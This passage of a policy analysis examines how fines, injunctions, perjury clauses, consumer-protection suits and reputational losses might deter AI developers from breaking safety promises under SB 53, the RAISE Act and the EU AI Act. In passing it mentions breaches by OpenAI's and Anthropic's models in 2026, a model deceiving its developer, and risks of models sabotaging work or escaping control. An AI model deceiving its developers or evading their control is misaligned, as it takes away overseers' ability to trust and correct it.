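SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, but California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the state's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, may allow an injunction. The UCL lets a court stop a practice that breaks another law, and its remedies add to those in other statutes unless a law expressly provides otherwise. The state has asked for an injunction in its November 2026 suit against OpenAI.

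New York's attorney general can seek an injunction under the RAISE Act itself. Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law also lets the attorney general ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business, though a single skipped test might not qualify.

The orders a judge could issue under either state's law also depend on the duties that law imposes. SB 1047 would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, so a court could have blocked a release on that ground. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act contain no such ban. A company that follows a weak framework exactly and then releases a dangerous model may not have broken either law, and the attorney general would need another legal basis for an order to withdraw the model. For the most serious releases, the missing ban is probably a greater loss than the missing reference to injunctions.

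### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU AI Act comes closer to what SB 1047 would have allowed. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. To request measures against a systemic risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated concerns. It may first discuss the problem with the provider, and can make the provider's promises legally binding.

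The Commission can make such a request without first persuading a judge, which could save months, although the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The power covers the model's availability only in the EU.

The Act's own penalty for refusing to withdraw models is a fine under the usual ceiling, which is $1.2 billion for a developer with $40 billion in turnover. If a quarter of its sales were in the EU, the developer would keep about $27 million a day in revenue by refusing to withdraw all its models, and the maximum fine would equal about six weeks of those sales. In Cooter's terms, the fine behind the EU's power to stop sales is still a price, but a very high one compared with the profit from a single early release.

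In the United States, a judge can hold executives in contempt for knowingly violating an injunction, and can jail them in some cases. An injunction can therefore restore some of the personal legal risk that executives faced before legislators removed criminal penalties.

| Law or draft | Fine before harm | Order to stop before harm | Ban on unreasonably risky releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 5 draft | Yes | Injunctions only for an imminent threat; shutdown clause less restrictive | Yes |
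| SB 1047, final | Only for an imminent threat | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 | Yes | Not in the penalty section; possible under the UCL | No |
| RAISE Act, amended | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Commission can request restriction or withdrawal | No, but providers must reduce systemic risks |

### What the perjury clause added

The June draft of SB 1047 required a developer to certify each year, "under penalty of perjury", that it had complied with its safety duties. Its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the certification. The final version still required the signature but called the document a statement of compliance and dropped the reference to perjury.

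In California, perjury carries two to four years in custody. A company can pay its own fines and may be able to cover an executive's legal bills, but it cannot serve the executive's sentence. So if a fine amounts to minutes of the company's revenue, we cannot infer from the fine how the person signing would react to the risk of prison.

Suppose a chief technology officer will receive a $500,000 bonus if the model is released on time, and signing a false certificate carries a 1% chance of conviction. If she cares only about the average outcome, she should refuse to sign if a conviction would be at least as bad for her as losing $50 million. At a 0.1% chance, it would have to be as bad as losing $500 million. The threat of conviction is therefore a strong deterrent at 1% for someone with a valuable career, but a much weaker one at 0.1% unless she is unusually afraid of prison.

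The lower probability may be more accurate. As Brookings explains, prosecutors would have had to show that the officer wilfully stated something she knew was false, and they rarely bring perjury charges or win convictions. Executives who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed perjury, contrary to the claim promoted by the start-up investor Y Combinator that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The clause would have been most useful against the managers in the running example, who released a model without its promised check and then claimed they had followed their framework.

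The perjury clause would also have increased the number of officials who could enforce the law. County district attorneys prosecute most crimes in California, so one of them might still have brought charges if the attorney general had decided not to sue. According to Brookings, some people warned that an ambitious prosecutor could use the clause adversarially. Even an unsuccessful investigation could put an executive through years of worry and legal work.

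Calvin points out that existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies would still have applied without the perjury clause. Brookings describes that law as civil liability, but Section 115 of California's Penal Code also makes it a felony to knowingly file a false or forged "instrument" with a public office. A company could dispute whether a safety statement counts as an instrument, which would make a prosecution less certain than under an express perjury clause. Section 115 might also cover false documents sent to the state under SB 53, but SB 53 does not require a named officer to certify compliance, so prosecutors would first have to establish who knew the documents were false.

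### Does personal liability change what companies do?

There is good theoretical reason to expect that penalties on individuals add to the deterrence from penalties on companies. In a 1993 article on whether employees should face fines and imprisonment, Polinsky and Shavell argued that a company can discipline its staff only in limited ways, such as dismissing a manager or withholding her bonus, while the state can impose harsher penalties, including prison. Personal penalties can therefore deter an employee who would ignore anything the employer might do, including one who expects to leave before the company pays.

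*What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 58 studies. It found the most consistent deterrent effects when regulators used several measures together, and little support for relying on punishment alone. Many of the studies measured penalties on companies, so they are only indirect evidence about personal liability.

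In 2002, after several accounting scandals, the US securities regulator ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their financial reports. This requirement closely resembles the certificate in SB 1047. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that share prices hardly reacted to whether a company's executives signed, so investors apparently learned little from the signatures. But executives may have checked their accounts more carefully before signing, which share prices on the day would not necessarily show.

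South Korea introduced a harsher penalty in January 2022. Under its Serious Accidents Punishment Act, executives whose neglect of safety duties causes a worker's death face at least a year in prison, though courts can impose a fine instead. At first, the law covered only workplaces with 50 or more employees and larger construction projects. According to the labour ministry, deaths in that group rose from 248 in 2021 to 256 in 2022, while deaths at smaller, exempt sites fell from 435 to 388. In 2023, deaths in the larger group fell to 244.

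A drop of four deaths in two years does not suggest a large effect, although accident numbers also vary with the economy and the amount of construction. Preventing accidents across a large company is also much harder than complying with the perjury clause, which an executive could do alone by refusing to sign a false document.

That makes the clause more promising against false statements than against unsafe practices in general. An executive who had to sign would probably ask for the outside experts' report, and a missing report would be hard to ignore. But she could also satisfy the law by admitting that the company had skipped the check. Under SB 1047's final version, that admission would have exposed the company to an injunction, but not to a fine unless the release did harm or posed an imminent threat.

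## Costs a violation brings beyond the statutory fine

A developer that releases a model without a safety check it promised risks more than a fine under SB 53. Officials may also sue it under general law, and customers may move to a competitor. In the formula G > pS + qL, L is the cost of these consequences and q is the chance that they follow. For a single violation, plausible estimates of qL range from almost nothing to more than the developer gained.

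### How a safety framework creates liability under other laws

Consumer law forbids companies from misleading customers, whatever the subject. If a developer's framework promises outside tests for every model and the company skips them, an attorney general can challenge the promise much as they would a false claim about a car's brakes. They can do so even if no statute required the company to publish a framework.

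Florida is using this approach against OpenAI. On June 1, 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and their chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns suicides, shootings and harm to children that the state blames on ChatGPT, but one part closely resembles the early release in the running example. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up the 2024 launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and did one week of safety evaluation instead of months, and that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time.

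Florida also cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the safety procedure the company published voluntarily. The state says the framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems by experts and outside auditors. Florida claims, among other things, that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. OpenAI could reply that it had rated GPT-4o a medium risk, so the requirement for high-risk systems did not apply.

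The state is seeking up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Under Florida law, a violation is willful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state does not have to prove intent to deceive. Florida says tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum would be $200 million, or 200 times SB 53's ceiling for one violation.

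Florida also seeks damages, an injunction and disgorgement, which is a court order to give up profits made through unlawful conduct. Unlike a fixed fine, disgorgement grows with the gain from a violation. But unless disgorgement is certain, the violation is still profitable on average. The same is true of an order to withdraw a model for as long as it was on sale too early. A Florida court might also order a company to give up only the profits it made in Florida.

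Nine of the ten counts name Altman as well as the company. General law can therefore put an executive's own money at risk, unless the company reimburses him, even though SB 53 does not require any executive to certify compliance.

The suit is weaker evidence about violations that hurt nobody, because it came two years after the GPT-4o launch and after several deaths. A broken safety promise can strengthen a case about visible harm, but it may not prompt a suit on its own.

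### How California counts violations

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 17206*. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17536* shows that the state's False Advertising Law allows another $2,500, and one misleading statement can violate both laws. District attorneys and some city and county lawyers can also sue under the UCL, so a developer can face a suit even when the attorney general is too busy to bring one.

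The consumer laws' $2,500 penalty is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but courts can count far more violations under them. In a 1973 case against Jayhill, a company that sold encyclopedias door to door, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the false claims. A state appeals court later held that a newspaper advertisement was at least one violation, plus one for each person who read or responded to it. By that reasoning, a false statement on a developer's website could count as one violation for every Californian who read it.

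In the largest modern example, a trial court found that Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon had misled doctors and patients about the risks of surgical mesh implants. The court counted 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law, according to Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson*, and imposed $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of nearly $344 million.

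An appeals court removed about $42 million of that because the state had counted thousands of sales visits, meals and health fairs without evidence of what the sales staff said at them. The remaining $302 million became final when the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*.

A written framework avoids the problem that cost California the $42 million, because everyone can see what the company promised. The number of people the statement reached is harder to establish. If the probability of enforcement is 0.07, as estimated earlier for a skipped check under SB 53, and the penalty for each reader is $1,250 under each consumer law, a court would have to count about 65,000 readers to make the early release unprofitable.

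Few people read technical safety reports, but many more would see the same claim in an advertisement, so a cautious company can reduce its exposure by keeping safety claims out of its marketing. Judges can also set a much smaller amount per violation, though the UCL requires them to consider the defendant's wealth, which favors a larger penalty for a large developer.

Intentionally violating a UCL injunction carries a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation (Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023)). For a company earning $110 million a day, the threat of contempt matters much more than this penalty.

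### Claims by shareholders

US securities law also forbids a developer that sells shares, privately or publicly, from making false or misleading statements that would matter to a reasonable investor. If such a statement appears in the registration documents for a public offering, investors can recover losses from the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. This matters for Anthropic, which has filed to sell shares to the public.

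Safety claims have led to securities penalties in another industry. In 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX. Its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million himself. Neither admitted the charges.

Investors would find it harder to sue the developer that skipped its outside check, because they usually have to show that they lost money when the truth came out. If nobody is hurt and the share price doesn't move, they can recover little. Courts also tend to dismiss suits over vague statements, such as a claim that safety is central to a company's mission, because no sensible investor would rely on them. A specific promise of outside testing is easier to sue over, which gives developers' lawyers another reason to keep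 frameworks vague.

### Two kinds of violation and two very different losses

Besides lawsuits, L includes any business the company loses because people no longer trust it. Economists have tried to measure this loss from share prices.

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 cases of financial misrepresentation that US federal authorities brought against companies from 1978 to 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value when news of the misconduct came out. The study attributes about a quarter of that loss to the correction of share prices that false accounts had inflated, just under 9% to expected fines and settlements, and the remaining two thirds to lost reputation. Lost reputation here means the profits that investors expected the companies to lose as customers, suppliers and lenders demanded better terms or left.

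By this estimate, the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the total legal penalties, which averaged $23.5 million per company. For every dollar of inflated value, a company lost that dollar plus another $3.08, of which $2.71 came from damage to its reputation.

The method counts any loss without another identified cause as reputational, so the figure may include other losses, such as the cost of replacing managers. The figure also covers only companies that got caught. Karpoff and colleagues note that enforcement cases equalled about 40% of the number of companies that restated their accounts, a very rough sign that the chance of getting caught was substantial. Skipped AI safety checks are probably harder to detect than false accounts, since public companies' accounts at least go through a yearly audit.

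The result for pollution was nearly the opposite. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value when they broke environmental laws, but that the losses were about the same size as the legal penalties, so reputational damage accounted for little or none of them. They used 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. For each violation, they measured how far the share price moved, beyond what would be expected from the wider market, over two days around the first press report. They had documented fines for 148 of the cases.

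*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced this result and then repeated the analysis with newer cases. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and the average reputational penalty was again statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The usual explanation is that people punish a company more for harming them than for harming strangers. A lender that learns a company faked its accounts fears for its own money and will charge more for the next loan. Someone who buys paint from a company that polluted a distant river gets the same paint as before. The accounting study supports this explanation, since reputational losses were larger for companies that relied more on trust that a contract could not fully replace.

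### Which kind frontier AI violations resemble

Most violations of frontier AI laws look more like pollution, because the catastrophic risks these laws address fall mainly on people who have no dealings with the developer. If a company skips testing its model for biological weapons risks, a bank that uses the model to summarize documents still gets the product it paid for. A missing quarterly risk summary is unlikely to bother any customer.

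Violations that endanger customers are closer to the accounting cases. If a developer lied about testing whether its AI agents stay within their instructions, a business that gives one of those agents access to its computers might reasonably fear for its own systems and doubt the developer's other assurances. For such violations, L could be much larger than the fine.

Even a small reaction by customers could deter a developer. Suppose the skipped check has a 20% chance of becoming public, the same as the earlier estimate of its chance of being detected. If half of lost revenue would have been profit, losing customers worth 0.3% of a year's revenue would cancel out the $11.5 million gain on average. But the pollution studies suggest that even 0.3% might be too much to expect when customers are not at risk.

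Multiplying a fine by the accounting study's ratio of 7.5 would not give a reliable estimate of L. The ratio is an average for one kind of misconduct, and nothing suggests that reputational losses rise or fall in proportion to a fine. For example, a 90% cut in the fine for lying to customers could leave them just as offended by the lie.

### How customers, investors and insurers have reacted

So far, AI developers show little sign of having lost many customers over safety failures. In the third quarter of 2026, when the public learned of the breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, OpenAI's revenue reportedly rose by nearly 50%, and Anthropic earned more than in the first half of the year.

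Both companies might have grown faster without the incidents, and many business customers have contracts they can't leave immediately. OpenAI's run rate then stayed roughly level from September to November, but competition or ordinary variation could explain that just as well as lost trust. Still, if customers punished safety failures as heavily as markets punish false accounts, these figures would probably be worse.

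Investors also seem to have tolerated OpenAI's testing problems. In July 2024, the press reported that the company had shortened its evaluation of GPT-4o. By June 2026, the Florida Attorney General put OpenAI's valuation at more than $850 billion, up from about $17 billion less than four years earlier. Investors had many other reasons to pay more, so the increase shows only that any loss of trust was small compared with the demand for AI.

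In late 2025, according to the Financial Times, insurers including Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some business policies. A blanket exclusion treats careful and careless developers alike, so insurance would add to L only if an insurer charged a developer more, or refused to cover it, for breaking its safety promises.

### Publicity and its effect on other companies

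Publicity can also deter companies that have not been caught. The best evidence comes from workplace safety. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases to local and trade media about workplaces fined more than a cutoff of $40,000 to $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment, since workplaces fined just above and just below it are probably similar except for the press release.

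After an OSHA press release about one workplace, others in the same industry within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. The effect was weaker farther away but extended to about 31 miles, and fewer workers were injured or killed, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) cites research in which a typical inspection reduced later violations at the inspected site by 48%.

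Sometimes the publicity led directly to lost business. A week after OSHA publicized safety violations at a flavoring manufacturer, Starbucks ended its relationship with the company. A former head of OSHA said that company lawyers had told him their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

Frontier AI should suit this approach in one respect, because it has only a few large developers and their lawyers would read about a suit against any of them within hours. But the OSHA press releases improved safety only in areas with strong unions. Johnson concludes that employers were mainly trying to avoid costly responses from their own workers, who were the people in danger.

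AI engineers rarely have unions, but those with scarce skills can threaten to leave. They might do so if managers lied about a biological weapons test, but would be unlikely to over a missing quarterly summary. Publicity might therefore strongly deter lying about the test but have almost no effect on whether a company files its summaries.

California's reporting rules also limit publicity. SB 53 requires the state's annual reports on safety incidents and whistleblower complaints to aggregate the information and leave out anything that identifies the companies, so a developer's name would normally become public only through a lawsuit, a leak or its own disclosure.

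### What the AI law itself adds

One objection to counting these costs is that most of them exist without any AI law. Florida had no equivalent of SB 53 when it sued OpenAI, and it relied on a framework the company had published voluntarily. Boeing's investors didn't need an aviation disclosure statute to sue, either. If a developer would lose the same customers and face the same suits without SB 53, those losses are no reason to credit SB 53 with deterring it.

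The table estimates each cost separately for the developer that skipped its outside check and falsely said it had followed its framework. The amounts are illustrative, and rows that cover the same penalty or loss are alternatives.

| Cost to the company | Assumed size | Chance | Expected cost | Would it exist without SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 fine | $1 million | 0.07 | $70,000 | No |
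| Legal fees for defending a suit | $5 million | 0.1 | $500,000 | Only if another law also led to a suit |
| Consumer-law penalties, one violation of each law | $2,500 | 0.07 | $175 | Mostly |
| Consumer-law penalties, 10,000 readers | $25 million | 0.07 | $1.75 million | Mostly |
| No customers leave | None | 0.2 | None | Not applicable |
| Customers worth 0.5% of annual revenue leave for a year | $100 million in profit | 0.2 | $20 million | Mostly |

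A company that is sued pays legal fees even if it wins, so their expected cost depends on the chance of a suit, 0.1, rather than the chance of losing one. In this example, expected legal fees are seven times the expected fine. A suit under SB 53 would bring these fees even if no other law applied, though a quick settlement would reduce them.

SB 53 increases costs beyond the fine mainly by making them more likely. Its whistleblower protections could lead an employee to reveal a skipped check that would otherwise have stayed secret. If those protections raised the chance of a successful consumer suit from 0.05 to 0.07, and the suit cost the company $25 million, the law would add $500,000 to an expected cost that was already $1.25 million.

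The law also stops companies from withdrawing their promises altogether. After a suit like Florida's, a developer with a voluntary framework might decide that publishing nothing is safer. In California, a large developer does not have that option, so an attorney general can still check its statements against what it did.

A UCL claim over a duty that consumers never see depends almost entirely on SB 53. Failing to file a quarterly risk summary deceives no customer, so an enforcer would have to argue that the failure was an unlawful business practice because it broke SB 53. One missing summary would then add at most $2,500 to the fine, far less than the $50,000 the company saved.

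An AI law could also reduce outside costs if companies used it as a defense in other lawsuits. California courts recognize a "safe harbor" when another law clearly permits the conduct or bars the suit. In the mesh case, Ethicon claimed a safe harbor because federal regulators had reviewed its product instructions, but the appeals court disagreed. A developer whose framework no official had approved would have an even weaker argument. It might do better to cite SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith and argue that lawmakers had decided such statements should bring no liability, though no court has settled that question.

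The objection has less force in predicting what a company will do, because managers care about the total cost, not which law caused it. Under a $1 million ceiling, the fine and legal fees in the table have a combined expected cost of $570,000, so the company would still save money by dropping a $700,000 outside evaluation. Under SB 53's earlier $10 million ceiling, the expected cost would be $1.2 million, enough to deter the company from dropping it. But if a court would count 10,000 readers under the consumer laws, the total would exceed $2 million with either ceiling, and lowering the ceiling would not change the decision.

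That comparison assumes that cutting the fine doesn't change a violation's other costs. A smaller fine could attract less news coverage, and developers would pay less in legal fees if the attorney general brought fewer cases under SB 53. The drop in coverage may be modest if officials publicize their cases well, since the OSHA fines that changed other companies' behavior started at just over $40,000.

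## When small fines change what companies do

Small fines have worked against water pollution and workplace hazards, while one of the largest privacy fines ever imposed barely worried the fined company's investors. A fine's effect depends mostly on how much compliance costs and how easily others can see a violation, and the duties in frontier AI laws differ widely on both.

### Fines on paper mills

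Permits limit how much of two common pollutants American pulp and paper mills can release into the water, and large mills must report their emissions every month. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studies 217 of these mills using records from 1988 to 1996. The records show 423 violations but only 24 fines. The average fine was $48,000, and the smallest was $500.

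In the year after a mill was fined, the chance of a violation fell by about 64% at mills throughout the state. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others, and that difference could be due to chance. Managers at the other mills had apparently learned that the regulator was willing to issue fines. Formal warnings and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect.

The fines average about $2,700 across all 423 violations. A manager who calculated the expected sanction from that record would have seen little reason to worry. But a recent fine nearby probably made another seem much more likely. Shimshack and Ward also point out that a fine can bring bad publicity and a worse relationship with the regulator, which the $2,700 doesn't include.

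These results suggest that a 90% cut in fines may remove much less than 90% of the deterrence. Making a fine 1% larger reduced the chance of a violation by about 0.11%. If that relationship held for much bigger changes, a fine one tenth the size would lead to about 29% more violations than the full fine, but only half as many as no fine. But the estimate rests on just 24 fines, and its logarithmic scale assumes that raising a fine from $10,000 to $100,000 deters as much as raising it from $100,000 to $1 million.

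Small fines had advantages at the mills that they lack in AI. Permit limits were numbers, which left little room to dispute whether a mill had exceeded them. Mills could have prevented many violations with better maintenance or more attentive staff, which suggests that complying was often cheap. The small civil fines were also backed by a criminal penalty that SB 53 does not expressly include, since employees who deliberately falsified an emissions report could go to jail.

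Some mills may still have lied more in their reports after a fine, which would make the improvement look larger than it was. To check for this, Shimshack and Ward compared reports from months when an inspector was present with reports from other months and found no significant difference.

### Inspections and combined enforcement

Regulators usually inspect the places where they expect trouble, so inspected companies can look worse than others even when inspections help. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided this problem by comparing 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that were not inspected. In testimony to a congressional committee, Levine (2012) said the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs.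 The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

This is strong evidence that inspections prevent injuries but weaker evidence that fines do. An inspector may point out a hazard, order repairs and recommend a penalty in the same visit, so the comparison doesn't show which of these prevented the injuries.

At the paper mills, an additional inspection had much less effect than an additional fine. The mills already had about one inspection a year and reported their own emissions every month, so the regulator may have learned little from another visit. SB 53 provides no routine inspections of AI developers, and outsiders see only what a company publishes, so a first inspection of a developer might reveal far more than another inspection of a mill would.

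The review of corporate deterrence by Schell-Busey and colleagues found that, when laws, punitive sanctions and regulatory policy were each used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies. Even that result varied with the type of study.

The paper mill results are consistent with this, because the mills' fines came on top of monthly reports and yearly inspections. A regulator that has neither may change companies' behavior much less with the same $48,000 in fines.

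The research organization 3ie, which catalogs evidence on public policy, lists its confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues as low. The same four researchers later used their data to show the problems with combining studies of a subject as loosely defined as corporate crime (Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018), in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*). An average over very different offenses can't predict how a developer will respond to SB 53, but it gives a reason to doubt that fines work well without monitoring.

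*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found that the certainty of getting caught deters people from crime more than the severity of the punishment does. If companies behave the same way, a state that cuts its fines could recover some of the lost deterrence by catching more violators. But Nagin's evidence comes from ordinary criminal justice, and company boards may weigh risks differently from individual offenders.

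Research on regulation is less settled. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, cites two earlier studies in which the severity of punishment mattered more than its certainty. It also notes that no earlier field study of regulatory compliance, including the one on paper mills, had formally compared the two effects.

### Fines that failed to deter

The day-care study mentioned earlier is the best-known case of a fine that backfired. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) observed ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. Late pickups there rose from an average of 8 a week per center to more than 16. The other four centers averaged 10 a week at first and slightly fewer later. When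 the six centers dropped the fine after 12 weeks, lateness didn't fall.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer a second explanation besides guilt. The parents' contracts didn't specify what would happen to someone who was often late, so some parents may have feared that the center would eventually expel their child. Once the center announced a small fine, they assumed that nothing worse would happen. That would also explain why they kept arriving late after the fine ended, since they still had no reason to fear anything worse. The researchers could not tell from the study which explanation was right.

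A small fine in an AI law could have the same effect if managers mistakenly took $1 million to be the full cost of breaking a safety promise. A company that had been nervous about an undefined risk might relax once its lawyers could put a dollar figure on it.

The result doesn't apply to all fines. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Lateness fell in a French city that later fined parents for collecting children late. The city set higher fines for longer delays and for richer families, and it could exclude a child as a last resort. It had also explained to parents how their lateness affected the staff, so they may have continued to feel guilty about being late.

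Even an enormous fine may not be large for the company paying it. In July 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, for violating a 2012 order on users' privacy. When the Wall Street Journal reported on July 12 that the FTC had approved the settlement, Facebook's shares closed almost 2% higher, adding about $10 billion to its market value, or twice the fine.

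Facebook had told investors in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion, so its share price had already had time to adjust. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the fine failed, though critics often cite it as proof. Investors may have been relieved that the uncertainty was over, or that the settlement left the company's advertising business largely intact. If it was the latter, they had feared limits on how Facebook could use data more than they feared the fine.

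The share price also doesn't show what Facebook gained from the violations. The settlement required Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify the company's compliance personally, which matters more for deterrence than the market's reaction. He could face civil and criminal penalties for certifying it falsely.

### The conditions for a small fine

The formula used so far can be rearranged to show how likely punishment must be. A violation stops paying once

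p > (G − qL)/S

If a $1 million fine is the only cost of a violation, a company loses money on average by leaving out a $50,000 risk summary once the probability of punishment exceeds 5%. For a $700,000 outside evaluation, the probability must exceed 70%. No probability is high enough to deter an early release worth $11.5 million. A small fine therefore works only if complying is cheap or the violation has other costs.

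The day-care fine failed on cost alone, since the rule was clear and the centers charged parents every time.

Even when complying is cheap, a small fine changes what a company does only if it is reasonably likely to be collected. A clear duty helps, because the company has less room to argue that it complied. Violations must also be visible to someone who can act on them, as at the mills, where a number in a monthly report showed whether a mill was over the limit.

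Regulators also have to keep imposing fines. At the mills, the effect of a fine dropped from 64% in the first year to about 27% in the second, probably because managers gave more weight to recent events. A single successful case under SB 53 might influence every large developer for a year, but the effect might not last much longer without further cases.

Outside costs reduce the fine needed to deter a violation. If omitting the risk summary would cost the company $40,000 in expected legal fees and lost business, a $1 million fine needs only a 1% chance of being imposed to deter the omission. A small fine can also trigger outside costs by bringing a violation to public attention, which is why OSHA's press releases made its fines more effective.

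### Three duties compared

The table applies these conditions to three duties in SB 53. The gains are illustrative, and the last column assumes a full $1 million fine and no outside costs.

| Breach | Gain to the company | Can outsiders see it? | Probability of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not publishing a framework, when the company already has a similar policy | $20,000 | Yes | 2% |
| Not publishing a framework, when the company would have to write one | $300,000 | Yes | 30% |
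| Not reporting an incident that would not embarrass the company | $20,000 | Seldom | 2% |
| Not reporting an incident that could lead to lawsuits or lost customers | $5 million | Only if it leaks or victims come forward | No probability is enough |
| Releasing a model three weeks before a promised check is finished | $11.5 million | Sometimes | No probability is enough |

A small fine works well for enforcing a requirement to publish a framework. Anyone can check whether the document is on the company's website, and writing it costs little. Since the framework can be vague, the company has little reason to break the law by not publishing one.

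Even when outsiders can see that a company hasn't published a framework, they may not be able to tell whether SB 53 required one. Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese company Alibaba, has no published framework, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety. Alibaba easily exceeds the law's $500 million revenue threshold, but SB 53 covers it only if it has also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and outsiders may not know whether it has.

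Incident reports are harder to assess because the gain from hiding one depends on what happened. Victims or journalists may discover a harmful incident anyway, but perhaps only a few employees would know that a model had deceived its developer. A fine for not reporting that kind of deception would deter companies mostly through the risk that an employee reveals it.

SB 53's confidentiality rules probably encourage honest reporting. They limit the publicity that might deter other companies, but a company also loses less by reporting honestly than it would if its report appeared on a public website under its name.

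A small fine is least useful when following the framework would delay a profitable release. The $11.5 million in the table comes from comparing an early release with waiting for the outside check. But a company that foresees the delay has a third option, because SB 53 allows it to weaken its framework before the release.

If rewriting the framework takes $50,000 of staff time and causes some embarrassment, the company avoids only that by breaking the framework instead. A $1 million fine might well deter the breach, but the company would then lawfully change its promise and still release the model without the check. The fine would have kept the company's conduct consistent with its published framework, which is useful to anyone relying on that document, but it would not have made the release safer.

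### What developers published under SB 53

Anthropic published its framework for complying with SB 53 on December 19, 2025, 13 days before the law took effect. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risks that a model might sabotage people's work or escape their control. It sorts models' capabilities into tiers, describes safeguards, and explains how the company protects its models from theft and responds to incidents.

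Other large developers also published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Its evidence runs to June 3, 2026, so some of these documents may have appeared after January 1.

The institute's panel of seven experts graded the five companies' frameworks from B- for Anthropic to D for xAI. It criticized some for lacking numerical risk thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. At xAI, it found no procedure linking a breach of a risk threshold to the decision to release a model. If a company doesn't have to do anything when it crosses a threshold, it can hardly violate its framework by crossing one, so a higher fine would not make such a framework much stricter.

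Most of this publishing started before SB 53, so the law can't be credited with all of it. AI companies began to publish safety policies voluntarily in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, including all five named above. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Sixteen companies had promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later.

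California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks" (reproduced in the dataset *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026)). They justified the law by saying that not every company's reporting was consistent or sufficient. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said companies covered by SB 53 were "basically already doing these things" (Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025)). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly concludes that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice.

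The requirement to publish a transparency report with each new model also added little that was new. Developers often release a model with a system card, which describes its abilities and test results. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that a company complies if its cards already contain the required information.

So a developer's compliance with the publication duties is weak evidence that a $1 million fine deters, because most of these companies would probably have published something even without a fine. The best evidence that laws changed anything is that companies published fuller content as the deadlines approached. But the EU has its own framework requirements, with fines for the largest companies of up to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so a company that expanded its framework in early 2026 may have been responding mainly to the EU's rules.

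### Whether the law keeps promises in place

SB 53 might do more to keep companies' safety frameworks in place than to get them created. Anthropic argues that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments when models become more capable or competition grows. Even a small fine would be useful if it did this, since companies can easily promise safety tests while the tests are cheap.

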